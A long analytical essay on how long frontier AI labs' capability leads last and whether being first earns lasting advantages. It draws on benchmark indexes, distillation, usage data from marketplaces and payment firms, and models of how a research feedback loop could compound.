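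The case is worrying for AI because Boeing faced stronger restraints than most labs do. It needed the regulator's approval for the design, depended on repeat purchases from airlines, and could expect lawsuits if people died. No regulator certifies AI models as thoroughly as aircraft, and victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack might struggle to prove which model the attacker had used.

Regulators could also limit the harm from the 737 MAX once they recognised the danger. After the second crash, they grounded the plane worldwide, and the grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. They would have no comparable way to recall an AI model whose weights had been stolen, and a first accident might do too much damage before they could respond.

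## How long frontier labs' leads last

The best public AI model typically keeps first place for about seven weeks, whereas pioneers in the post-war consumer markets that Golder and Tellis studied typically led for five years. Time at the top of a ranking is only one measure of a lab's lead. Others are the model's margin over the next model, converted into months of progress, and the time until a rival releases something as good. In November 2026, the same lead was more than four months by one of these measures and at most eight days by another.

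### Putting every model on one scale

Most of the figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, standard tests of AI models, into one score. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because once the best models score close to 100% it no longer shows which is better.

For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's result from its ECI. On a hard benchmark, the curve stays near zero until the ECI is high. Epoch estimates the curves and the models' ECIs together, choosing the values that best fit the actual results, so its staff don't have to decide which benchmarks are hard. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling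 in the length of tasks that models could complete in METR's tests.

Epoch AI needs results on only four benchmarks to score a model, and the error bars are wide. In its July 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 (confidence interval 158.4 to 170.3) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 (158.2 to 169.2). The overlap probably overstates the uncertainty in comparing them, since frontier models are evaluated on many of the same tests and an odd mix of tests would shift both scores in the same direction. But a difference of 0.3 points is still far too small to show which model was better.

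Scores also change after the fact, because Epoch re-estimates every model when new results come in. In June, ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, but a few weeks later the order was reversed. In data that Epoch AI published with an analysis running to late May, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex at 155.9, which OpenAI had released two weeks before Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the July data, Gemini 3.1 Pro had dropped to 155.1, while GPT-5.3 Codex was still at 155.9. Whether Google took the lead in February 2026 therefore depends on which version of the index one uses.

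### From a year to seven weeks

Epoch AI reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-4 had topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the second-longest stay in first place, by OpenAI's o1, had lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's run in February 2024, and the median stay was about seven weeks.

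The Decoder offers two readings of this history: GPT-4 was an outlier that rivals needed a long time to match, and competition has since become much fiercer. The pace of progress probably also matters. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by less than one point, so the best public score had hardly moved in a year. Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before. Faster progress gives rivals more chances to overtake the leader, as Lieberman warned about technological leads in general.

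The seven weeks are for models, and a lab often replaces its own. On the July 2026 scores, OpenAI was in front from December 11, 2025 until at least June 9, 2026, with four models in succession. To find out how far a lab is ahead, it makes more sense to ask how long another lab took to match each model. Epoch's July scores give these answers for some recent leaders:

| Model and score | Released | First rival to match it | Lead |
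|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (150.0) | August 7, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.4) | 15 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro (153.4) | November 18, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.7) | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (154.7) | December 11, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (155.6) | 8 weeks |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (157.9) | March 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (158.3) | 12 weeks |

Some of these leads are longer than seven weeks, but none reaches four months. Their lengths are inexact because they depend on how close a score must be to count as a match. Fable 5 came out less than seven weeks after GPT-5.5 Pro and scored 0.3 points lower. If that counts as a match, GPT-5.5 Pro's lead lasted less than seven weeks. Otherwise, it was still ahead in July.

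The pattern seems to have continued since. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came out in July with a score of 159, according to Smol AI, but did not raise the index's top score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out in September, scored 169 and held the record for about two months, until November 9.

Leads this short give a lab little advantage in some of the models described earlier. In Gan's model, a lab seven weeks ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 36% chance of winning the prize, barely better than the 33% it would have with no lead. In Armstrong's model, the leader's safety level depends directly on its lead, so it could take very few precautions. But both models are about the labs' real positions, and product release dates are an imperfect guide to those.

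### Why a five-point lead closed within eight days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* of November 11 that it scored 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a five-point lead equals about 4.3 months of progress. But on November 17, Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's next model had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

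At its recent pace, the frontier as a whole would take 4.3 months to rise from 169 to 174. But by November 9, OpenAI had been working on a successor to GPT-6 Astra since releasing that model in September. The five-point gap was between Anthropic's newest model and OpenAI's last published one, not whatever OpenAI was already running internally.

Margins between released models can be misleading. In a hypothetical example, two equally capable labs each improve their internal models by 14 points a year. Each releases its latest model every four months, always two months after the other lab's release. Every new model then beats the rival's last one by about 2.3 points because it contains two more months of work. First place changes hands every two months, and each new leader appears to be two months ahead, even though the labs' internal models are always equally good.

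Suppose one of the two labs is a month ahead. First place still changes hands every two months. That lab's releases take the lead by 3.5 points and the other lab's by 1.2, but with error bars as wide as the ECI's, it would take many releases to notice the difference. Frequent changes of leader are therefore good evidence that no lab is far ahead, but we can't tell from them whether the labs are tied or one leads by several weeks.

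Google's recent history fits this explanation. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own index of model intelligence, ranked Google seventh among AI labs. By early November Google was first. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on that index. Google is unlikely to have made up so much ground in about two months. The September ranking more likely reflected how long it had been since Google's last big release.

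How many months a gap in points represents also depends on how fast capabilities are improving. Before progress accelerated in April 2024, a five-point gap would have represented about eight months instead of four. When progress speeds up, as it might if labs automate their research, a rival that stays exactly two months behind falls further behind in capability.

### How far behind the followers are

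Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the weights, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of about three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months from January to late May 2026.

To get the newer figure, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. Because scores are uncertain, it repeatedly drew random samples of the benchmark results and recalculated the index for each. An open model counted as caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the samples. This is a generous test, and under a stricter one that requires the open model to have the higher score, the average lag was six months.

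The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, with a score of about 151. No closed model had scored that high until Gemini 3 Pro reached 153 on November 18, 2025. Under the stricter test, Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind on the day it came out, and the lag grew by a day every day until a better open model appeared.

The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap has grown, because Epoch calculated the earlier figure differently and its 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap has also varied a lot. In the summer of 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model. Both averages may be too low, because developers seem to tune open-weight models more aggressively to public benchmarks, and these models seem to do worse on private ones.

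Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but estimates of the lag behind the frontier are somewhat higher for Chinese labs as a group than for open-weight models. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, draws largely on Epoch's work and puts Chinese labs six to seven months behind the American frontier. It estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods.

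The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that their advantage in compute alone should give the top American labs a lead of about 13 months over Chinese labs. The American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad, and IFP bases its estimate on how capability has grown with compute in the past. It estimates that Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead, and distillation helps Chinese labs about as much as quadrupling their compute would.

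Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves a lag close to the one Epoch measured. This match is only limited support for the estimates, because ChinaTalk describes the evidence on distillation as scarce, and something else could account for the difference. If Chinese labs got more out of each chip, the 13-month figure would be too high, and losing access to American models would set them back less. ChinaTalk rejects this explanation, citing Epoch's Anson Ho, who argues that labs short of compute have no obvious advantage in finding more efficient methods. Labs with more compute can run more experiments and can also copy Chinese discoveries.

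A single release can also make the average lead look out of date. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's index when it launched on July 16, 2026, with 57 points to Fable 5's 60. No model had scored more than 56 before Fable 5 launched on June 9, so by this measure Moonshot was just over five weeks behind. A leading lab that counted on a six-month lead over Chinese competitors would have been wrong that week, although this was one model on one index, and a follower always looks best on the day of a launch.

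### How followers catch up

To distil a model, a follower sends it a very large number of prompts, collects the replies, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The most useful replies include the reasoning that led to the answer, because the follower's model can then learn the method as well as the result. The follower still needs a capable model to start from, but it avoids much of the expensive trial and error that gave the leader's model its skills.

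ChinaTalk describes a February 2026 disclosure in which Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Claude and Chinese distillers, who train their own models on Claude's outputs. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software by itself. By September, Anthropic was reporting that Alibaba had run a campaign of 151 million exchanges aimed at software engineering and long tasks.

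Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to spot attempts to extract it. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that these measures reduce the amount of data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI's testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. If these figures hold up, the labs' leads over distillers could lengthen.

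There are good reasons to doubt that labs' defences against distillation will preserve their leads. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models improved dramatically when trained on the reconstructions. In coding, much of the valuable information stays visible, because a developer can see each step as Claude edits files and runs tests on their computer, and a rival can run the finished code to check that it works. The labs' defences are therefore weakest in coding, which is also where a lasting lead would be most valuable because it is the most important skill for automating AI research.

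ChinaTalk uses the word "drafting" rather than "distillation" for how trailing labs benefit from leaders' work, after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. A lab a few months behind can adopt methods the leader has already shown to work, without paying for the experiments that failed. It can also buy, at a much lower price, the training data and practice environments that leading labs bought when they were new. Information also spreads when researchers read each other's blog posts and talk at parties, and spies can steal secrets or model weights.

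A lab that delays a release loses less ground to a fast follower, because the follower has less to learn from while the model is held back. In ChinaTalk's example, drafting (learning from the leader's releases) is worth six months to Chinese labs, and American labs keep each new model private for an extra six months. The Chinese labs then have about six months' less progress to learn from, so the gap between the two countries' best models may hardly change. The same delay would set Anthropic back much more against OpenAI or Google, which can build a competing model without drafting. A lab can therefore exaggerate what it would lose through caution by citing Chinese competition when its closest rivals are American.

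### Models the public cannot use

Public indexes only cover models that outsiders can test, and labs often withhold their best models from outsiders for months. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but at first gave it only to selected partners because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. The public got a model of the same class when Fable 5 came out on June 9, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #172*. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, it was three ECI points ahead of the best public model at the start of April, when the index showed OpenAI in first place.

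Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Partners had been using the model to find and fix bugs before its public release, which probably explains much of the increase, though the timing alone can't prove it.

Governments can also delay a model's release after a lab has developed it. *GPT-5.6 arrives, but only for approved partners* (2026) reports that OpenAI withheld GPT-5.6 from the public at the US government's request, while export controls restricted access to Anthropic's best models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July. A ranking made in the weeks before that release would have reflected negotiations with the US government more than which lab was ahead.

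ChinaTalk's article adds about two months to the American lead over China because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their best models internally for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. The author presents this as a personal estimate. Between two American labs, the adjustment could favor either one, depending on which holds its models back longer. Their release dates show the right gap only if both wait equally long. A lab that waits three months longer than its rival can be well ahead while appearing to trail.

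For a lab that uses its models to do research, the lead in unreleased models matters most. Rivals can't distil these models. They also can't see how capable the models are, so they may relax when they should worry or, perhaps more often, race to close a lead that doesn't exist.

### Leads in one field

An overall score can hide large differences between fields, and Epoch also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In June 2026, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro were practically level on the overall index. That month, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Fable 5 had solved 88% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.5. The lead in mathematics didn't last long either, as GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest problems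 when it launched in September, according to Latent Space.

By November, first place depended on the kind of work. Figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* show three different leaders on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Anthropic | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (FrontierSWE v2) | 69.9% (Fable 5.2) | 65.5% | 61.2% |
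| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4% (Fable 5.2) | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 74.6% (Mythos 5.2) | 68.1% | 64.8% |

Mythos 5.2, the leader in scientific research, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, and customers have to apply to use it. The strongest cybersecurity models are often restricted in the same way. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing, and that OpenAI limited the model to approved security customers. Overall rankings of public models are a poor guide to who leads in fields like cybersecurity, where a lead could also do the most damage.

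With so many benchmarks, a lab can usually find some on which it wins. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* noted that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it drew attention to tests on which the model had beaten Fable. To try to avoid this problem, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* used only tests run under comparable conditions, which it found were rare. Of the nine it kept, Astra won five and Fable 5.1 won four.

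Test conditions can change a score by about as much as the gap between two labs. In September, Journal du Net reported a Terminal-Bench-Science score of 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra, while the Hindustan Times table lists 68.1% for the same model and benchmark. That 3.5-point difference is more than half of Mythos 5.2's winning margin. Epoch reduces the risk of selective reporting by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, but it still relies partly on scores that developers publish.

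A lead can also be limited to difficult work. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz judged that Fable 5.2 was not appreciably better for most purposes than Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's own cheaper model, but recommended Fable for long or complex tasks. A lab trying to automate its research would notice such a lead, even though most customers might never notice it.

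## What being first has earned in AI

Even a lead of a few weeks can be valuable to a frontier lab if the benefits outlast it. Choi and colleagues name three possible sources of first-mover advantage in AI: the data that users generate, the cost of switching suppliers, and the research feedback loop. A famous brand and easier access to money and skilled staff may also help. The best evidence is on switching, because marketplaces and payment companies can see what customers buy.

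### What happens when a new model comes out

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models from different labs. They pay by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and can change models with very little work, so switching costs should be as low there as anywhere.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025, with 16,584 daily observations, and looked closely at three releases. Each new model gained users quickly, then its usage levelled off within a few weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took its users mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's previous model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro grew without an obvious drop in the use of other models.

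*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) followed usage on OpenRouter until December 2025 and added data on firms that use models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It found the same pattern when Claude 4 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Elon Musk's company xAI won a very large share of usage within a week of launching Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025, partly by making it free on a popular coding app, but usage of the other leading models stayed on trend.

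If a lab's new model mostly replaces its own old one, launching a few weeks late should cost the lab fairly little, because its customers keep paying for the old model in the meantime. But the evidence that new models mostly replace their own predecessors is weaker than the sample sizes suggest. Each case study compares usage shortly before and after one launch, with no control group. The market was also growing so fast that a rival could lose potential customers without its usage falling. After Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, for example, usage of Claude 3.7 Sonnet flattened, but not abruptly enough to attribute the change to the launch.

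Claude's users were loyal even when they had reasons to leave. In Fradkin's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%, yet Claude had more usage. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop where Fradkin presented this research, offers three explanations for such loyalty: trying a new model takes effort, developers have built their software around the old one, or models differ in ways benchmarks miss. The first two would protect a lab that arrived early, but if the third is right, a rival could win those customers by making a model they liked better.

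Customers respond less to price than one might expect, even when they can get the identical model elsewhere. Demirer and colleagues estimated this response from day-to-day changes in hosts' prices on OpenRouter, where several companies can host the same open-weight model. By their preferred estimate, a host that cut its price by 10% gained about 12% more usage, so its revenue hardly changed. Customers may react more strongly to a price difference that lasts for months.

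Many customers also don't need the newest model. In December 2025, the best model on OpenRouter scored above 0.7 on an index of ability, but 90% of the tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. Programmers used much stronger models than translators did. Being first to a new level of ability therefore helps a lab mainly with customers whose work is hard enough to need it.

The market is growing too fast for loyal customers to protect a lab's share of it. According to Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, monthly usage on OpenRouter grew 18-fold in the 11 months after September 2025. A lab that started with half the usage and kept all of it, but gained no more, would have ended with less than 3%. xAI led the platform by tokens from September to November 2025 and then dropped out of the top five.

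### Firms add suppliers more often than they leave them

*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) collects figures showing that OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. Yet only 11% of corporate teams had changed supplier in the past year, while two-thirds had upgraded to a newer model from a supplier they already used.

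These figures are consistent because companies tend to add new labs as suppliers rather than replace existing ones. The average company's spending rose from about $4.5 million to $7 million over two years. If a company had spent half of the $4.5 million on OpenAI and then kept that amount the same, OpenAI's share of its budget would have fallen from 50% to 32%.

Ramp, which provides company payment cards and spending software, has more recent data on its own customers. In October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, up from 16.6% a year earlier, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). OpenAI's share was 40.6% in both months.

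Spending by companies buying AI for the first time shifted faster. In early December 2025 it was split 60 to 40 in OpenAI's favour. By mid-March 2026 Anthropic was getting more than 73% of it, according to Ramp data reported in Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026). OpenAI had launched the first hugely popular AI product and had once led the capability rankings for a year, but neither advantage secured it the next wave of business customers.

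Ramp's customers include many technology and fast-growing firms, so they may switch more readily than most companies. Counting customers can also mislead, because the decisions of a few very large buyers could matter more than everything in the index. *Anthropic Aktie*, a German article for investors, cites a Ramp estimate that 1% of companies provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue.

It is less clear how many firms divide their work between labs. In Demirer and colleagues' Azure data, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms did over 90% of their work with a single model. The researchers conclude that firms were mostly experimenting. But only OpenAI's models were widely used on Azure then, so many of these firms may have been choosing between two OpenAI models. Fradkin found a broader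 mix in coding apps such as Cline, where Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all had substantial usage, though each app's usage combines many users who may each stick to one lab.

A lab can keep its customers even when they move away from one of its models. The software company Vercel runs a gateway that, like OpenRouter, makes it easy to swap models. In August 2026, nine in ten teams using Anthropic's expensive Claude Fable 5 on the gateway reduced their use of it, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. More of them moved to Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 than to other models, and Anthropic still received 64% of spending on the gateway. Its share had been at least 61% every month since December.

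Anthropic kept this position at high prices. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* puts its July share at 65.1% of spending and 30% of tokens, so its average price per token was about 4.4 times that of all other labs combined. This looks like strong customer loyalty, but it is odd evidence for first-mover advantage, since OpenAI was selling access to its models first. Anthropic may have been early in a narrower market. Programmers already preferred its models in early 2025, and coding became the largest use of AI on OpenRouter. Golder and Tellis's early leaders succeeded in a similar way, by entering after the pioneer but leading when the market took off.

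### Two weeks of Gemini 4 Neon

On November 18, 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, a model for programming and autonomous agents that costs 25% less than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On a Sunday soon after, OpenRouter's customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year, according to Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026). A month earlier, Google had received about a quarter of the total spent on the two companies' models. Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026) put Google's new share at 51.5%, more than ten points higher than the week before.

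Both reports draw on OpenRouter's data, so the second does little to confirm the first. A three-point lead on one day could disappear the next, and Sunday is not a typical day. Among Ramp's customers, it accounted for only 6.3% of the week's AI usage in the third quarter of 2026, because companies do most of their AI work during office hours. If Anthropic depends more than Google on customers who work on weekdays, a Sunday count would overstate Google's share. The rise from a quarter to a half over a month is stronger evidence than the one-day lead.

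OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that the company's annualized revenue was $140 million in July 2026. If it still charged the 5.5% fee that Demirer and colleagues describe, its customers were spending about $2.5 billion a year on all labs' models. Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter, a rate of about $68 billion a year. According to Zonebourse, Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, estimates that 55% of large companies' spending on model access goes to Anthropic and 9% to Google.

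Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that customers took about two weeks to process more than 100 trillion tokens with Neon on Google's own service, reaching that total 50% faster than with any earlier Google model. As unwire.hk's *Google 稱 Gemini 4 Neon API 用量破 100 兆 tokens 達標快 50%* (2026) points out, token counts don't show how many people use a model, and Pichai didn't report revenue. Neither Google nor Anthropic leads OpenRouter by tokens. Chinese models account for about two-thirds of its traffic, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*, but they are so cheap that they earn far less per token.

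If Google's gains last, they will show that a follower with a good, cheaper model can catch up among developers within weeks. That would make being first less valuable in the long run, but a lab would still lose money by waiting. Suppose a lab earns as much as Anthropic did in the third quarter and loses a tenth of its customers during a four-week delay. It loses about $0.5 billion if those customers return when its new model comes out, but nearly $7 billion in the first year alone if they never return. The prize gap depends mostly on which case is closer to the truth, and OpenRouter's data point to the smaller loss.

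### ChatGPT's longer lead

ChatGPT is the best example of a lasting first-mover advantage in AI. OpenAI launched it in November 2022, and it held more than half of the market for AI assistants for about three and a half years. The Changelog reported that its share was 46.4% by the end of May 2026, compared with 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude. *ChatGPT Market Share Falls Below 50%* (Karanjkar, 2026) gives the underlying figures as 1.11 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. The percentages match each product's fraction of the combined user count, so a person who uses two assistants seems to count twice.

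Despite losing share, OpenAI kept its users. Later in the year it reported 1.2 billion weekly users, and it still had far more than any rival. No lab has kept developers for nearly as long.

Consumers may stay with ChatGPT because it is the name they know, because they have no reason to look elsewhere, or because it has adapted to them. Choi and colleagues expect personalisation to become a larger barrier to switching as AI agents learn their users' preferences, habits and circumstances, which a new supplier would have to learn again. Market shares can't distinguish between these reasons. It would help to know whether people who can move their chat history and saved preferences to a rival are more likely to leave.

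People who follow technology closely seem less attached. Burke's *Three-Way AI Race Emerges as ChatGPT Loses Early Lead Among Readers* reports a survey of The Information's readers in which about 60% used Claude, 57% ChatGPT and 56% Gemini. The percentages add up to 173, so many readers use more than one. ChatGPT had been well ahead in earlier surveys. These readers aren't typical consumers, but their habits may show what happens once people try the alternatives.

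Google gained 129 million Gemini users in five months even though it was not first. It can put a new model in front of people who already use its other products, as it did when it added Neon to Google Search for paying subscribers. This advantage comes from being large and works against smaller pioneers.

OpenAI's lead with consumers hasn't made it the richest lab either. Claude had less than a quarter of ChatGPT's monthly users in May, yet Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, close to the $35 billion OpenAI expected for the whole year. In the most recent quarter, OpenAI's operating loss was about $13.5 billion and Anthropic's was $567 million, according to Financial Times figures that Freedom Bunker repeats. A lab that rushed out a consumer product to copy ChatGPT's success might win many users who pay it little or nothing.

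### User data, money and talent

A lab with more users sees more prompts, corrections and complaints. It can use them to improve its next model, which attracts more users. Choi and colleagues cite British and Portuguese competition authorities that take this loop seriously, partly because unusual requests are hard to anticipate without a large user base. This user data may become more valuable if labs run short of good public text to train on.

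OpenAI's experience suggests that the loop is weak, or at least that rivals can overcome it. ChatGPT has had the most users since 2022, but first place in the capability rankings has changed hands many times since early 2024. If the data from those users were decisive, OpenAI should have pulled away from other labs. Still, OpenAI might have done worse without the data, or a billion casual chats may improve a model less than a smaller number of long coding sessions do.

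Money might matter more, because a lab that raises more can buy more chips. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, raising $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market debut on record. OpenAI was then struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, which it had cut from $30 billion. It had also postponed its own listing to the first half of 2027. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's listing.

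At OpenAI's latest rate of loss, $20 billion would last less than five months, though part of the loss is stock-based pay, which uses no cash. If investors have limited money for AI, the first lab to go public could leave too little for the second. But Anthropic also had faster growth and smaller losses, which would have attracted investors whichever lab went public first. OpenAI is the pioneer, yet it is the lab short of money. Investors seem to have rewarded recent growth more than an early start.

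Being first could help or hurt a lab in the competition for talent. A successful lab can offer researchers more computing power and valuable shares, but it also becomes the obvious place for rivals to recruit. Researchers who leave take their knowledge with them, and a contract can't easily stop them from using it. Market data don't show which effect is stronger.

### When a lead starts to feed itself

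Most of these advantages fade unless something renews them. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary leads from self-reinforcing ones. It defines a leader's economic advantage as decisive when the gap widens over time and the follower becomes less and less able to compete, regardless of the size of the lead at any one moment.

RAND identifies three processes that could widen the gap between a leader and its rivals. AI can improve itself, deployment can produce data that improves the product, and profits can pay for infrastructure that rivals can't match. The last two don't require AI to do any research. The spread of technology to followers works against all three, as do the time and cost of turning money into working data centres.

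The study simulated many combinations of these forces, because nobody knows their true strengths. Either followers caught up, or the feedback passed a critical level and even a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance. Followers also gained far more by acting while the gap was small than by trying to stop the leader later.

A simpler example shows why there is so little middle ground. Suppose a lead starts at six months, and each month feedback adds 5% to it while copying removes 10%. The lead shrinks by a net 5% a month, to a little over three months after a year. If the rates are swapped, it grows to almost 11 months. A small change in either rate can decide the outcome, and the two cases would be hard to tell apart for the first few months.

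By this test, OpenAI's lead in business sales was temporary. Its consumer lead has lasted longer but has been shrinking relative to Gemini, so it isn't self-reinforcing either. Anthropic's lead among businesses grew quickly in 2026 but may be slowing. From September to October, its customers on Ramp increased their token spending by only 0.5%, compared with 2.1% for OpenAI's, though one month of data isn't enough to establish a change in trend.

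### Would automated research make a short lead decisive?

The research feedback loop is the process most likely to pass RAND's test. Choi and colleagues cite Korinek and Vipra (2025), who argue that the loop could eventually put the leading lab so far ahead that it dominates the market.

But the loop speeds up followers too. If each lab's research speed depends only on how good its own models are, a lab two months behind a leader with the same methods and the same amount of compute will reach every stage exactly two months after the leader, however powerful the loop becomes.

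A two-month lead represents more progress when development speeds up. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, it amounts to about 2 points. If the pace doubled every six months, the same lead would amount to about 8 points after a year. A lead that once made little difference to customers could then give one lab a model that does work its rival's model cannot do at all.

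A short lead is decisive only if the leader can use it to do something the follower can't undo two months later. For example, the leader might sign long contracts for most of the available chips or win the largest customers for years. Otherwise the follower soon matches the models the leader has now, though by then the leader has better ones.

Labs' figures on how much of their work AI does are therefore easy to misread. Choi and colleagues mention Google's 2024 statement that AI generated more than 25% of its new code. The lab employees who signed the July 2026 letter thought automated research could be close, which suggests the loop has become much stronger. But writing code is only part of research. If coding takes 30% of a project's time and AI cuts that to zero, the project goes only 1.4 times as fast, because people still have to choose experiments and wait for results.

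Even a reliable measure of one lab's speed-up would not show whether that lab is gaining on its rivals. If a lab and its rival both do research three times as fast, neither gains on the other. Any advantage depends on the difference between their speed-ups, which no lab can calculate from its own records alone.

Most companies outside the AI industry have not handed their work over to AI in this way. Ramp's economists reasoned that if agents were working on their own, businesses would use a growing share of their tokens at weekends. But Sunday's share fell from 9.8% at the end of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, so the economists concluded that employees still start and supervise most of the work. Labs may be far ahead of their customers here, since they have the best models and the people who know most about using them.

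*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), a Lawfare article by two law professors, doubts that anyone can win by being first. It mainly disputes the idea of a race between the United States and China, but much of its argument applies to companies too. It argues that AI knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up often helps its competitors speed up as well. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI revealed little about its methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. But rivals could see that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later.

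Arbel and Tokson also argue that AI products have few network effects. Unlike a social network, a chatbot works equally well however many people use it. They cite Salib and Goldstein's argument that AI isn't a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several could. The data on switching mostly support them, although ChatGPT shows that a lead can last for years without strong network effects.

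They expect diminishing returns from automated research. Performance has improved steadily only as labs multiplied their computing power, and progress may run into shortages of hardware and electricity. They say a competitor would catch up soon after its own systems began to improve themselves. That follows if progress is slowing, but if it is speeding up, the gap in ability can keep growing.

The leaks they describe also depend on release. DeepSeek could respond to o1 because OpenAI had released it. If OpenAI had kept the model for its own research, rivals might not have known that the method worked.

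Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, because those industries depend on factories, large investments and know-how that is hard to write down. AI research today depends heavily on ideas and people, both of which can move between labs. If AI systems took over the research, a lab's research capacity would depend much more on how many chips it had, which would make AI more like the industries in which leads last.

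### The size of the prize gap now

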